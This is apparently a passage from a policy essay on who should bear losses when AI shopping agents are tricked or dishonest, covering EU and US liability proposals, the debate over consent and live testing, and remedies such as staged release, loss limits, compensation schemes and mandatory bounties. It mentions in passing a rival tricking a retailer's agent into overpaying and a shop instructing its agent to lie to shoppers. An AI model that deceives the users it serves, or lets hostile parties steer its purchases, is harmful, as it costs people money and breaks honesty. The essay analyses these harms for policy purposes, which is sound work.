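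The directive also deals with the problem Judd faced. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a defect exists if the claimant shows that it's likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

In the United States, three members of Congress have proposed a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would fit a case like the Medicare breach, but it might not help the shopper, who is the agent's user rather than a third party. The lie also wouldn't count as unintended if the shop had told its own agent to lie. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

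The CLAIM Act, a separate bill covered in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Such bills still need a workable standard for deciding when a developer is at fault. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that liability for severe harms is what would attach consequences to developers' other duties, but calls liability the hardest part of a proposed framework to define.

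Developers aren't always the ones who should cover the losses. Anderson expected trouble wherever the party able to protect a system doesn't suffer when it fails. Shoppers can't retrain an agent, so making them pay does little to get it fixed. But the company that built the shopping application may be better placed than the model's developer to add a price check, and the dishonest shop could stop lying. If the application's owner had to refund shoppers and could recover the money from the shop, both would have a reason to change.

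### The dispute over consent

Some losses will happen under any law, because no test includes every rival a system will meet. Owners can therefore learn things from live use that they can't learn from testing. People who emphasise this can also argue that delay harms users, who must do without a helpful product while testers look for flaws that may not exist.

Critics reply that people who never agreed to take part in a test shouldn't bear losses for the sake of what it reveals. Shoppers have at least chosen to use an agent, even if few read the terms. An honest shop can lose sales because someone else tricked that agent, even though the shop made no such choice.

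Recent political demands for testing before release are close to the critics' position, though they focus on public safety rather than consent. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked the Senate to require independent audits of advanced models and called for more examination before deployment (ARI, 2026). When the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline in November, Representative Celeste Maloy said that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

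A literal requirement for everyone's consent would rule out almost any system that deals with strangers. Drivers also put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and societies allow this partly because drivers must pass a test and carry insurance. A more reasonable demand, then, is that system owners take precautions and pay for the harm they cause.

The argument from learning is also incomplete, because owners learn nothing from failures they never notice. Even when they do learn, that doesn't explain why the customer should bear the loss.

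### Remedies and their costs

*Staged release*, which means giving a system to a few users before everyone else, limits early losses but also gives rivals fewer chances to reveal a flaw. Suppose a flaw takes an average of 100,000 hostile probes to find. At 1,000 probes a day, rivals would find it in about 100 days. If the owner releases the system to 1% of users and probing falls in proportion, finding it would take an average of 27 years, so a first stage in which nobody exploits the flaw would be very weak evidence that it is absent. A rival that finds it early may also wait for the full release before using it. The other users also have to wait for the product.

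*Loss limits* work even if nobody knows what the flaw is. The retailer's agent overpaid by €400 on each of 25 weekly orders, always within its price limit for a single order. A second limit that stopped the agent once it had paid €2,000 above usual prices in a week would have cut the weekly loss from €10,000 to €2,000. But if prices rose by the same amount for a legitimate reason, the agent would also stop after five orders, and staff would have to step in.

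The limits also have to work. In a Norwegian case that Anderson describes, thieves used stolen bank cards whose limits should have capped withdrawals and purchases at 11,000 kroner in total. One thief somehow obtained 18,000. The bank refunded the extra 7,000 without explanation and refused to refund the other 11,000.

*Compensation* moves the loss to someone better able to prevent it. British banks once turned away victims of phantom withdrawals. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making bank transfers, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. A similar scheme for AI agents would attract some false claims, since a buyer who regretted a purchase could say that someone had tricked the agent. Owners would need detailed logs to identify false claims, which would reduce their customers' privacy somewhat, and they would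 probably raise prices to cover the expense. Customers who never noticed an overpayment wouldn't file a claim.

*Mandatory bounties* would require owners to pay people who report flaws. If the law set higher rewards for flaws that harm bystanders, bounties could direct attention to weaknesses that rivals have no reason to look for. However, checking the reports may cost more than the rewards. An owner that received 1,000 reports a month, each taking an hour to check, would need about six full-time staff even if only 20 of the reports were valid. A large developer could afford this more easily than a small company with one shopping application. Bounty hunters would also need test accounts or simulated shops, because probing agents in live use could cost other people money.
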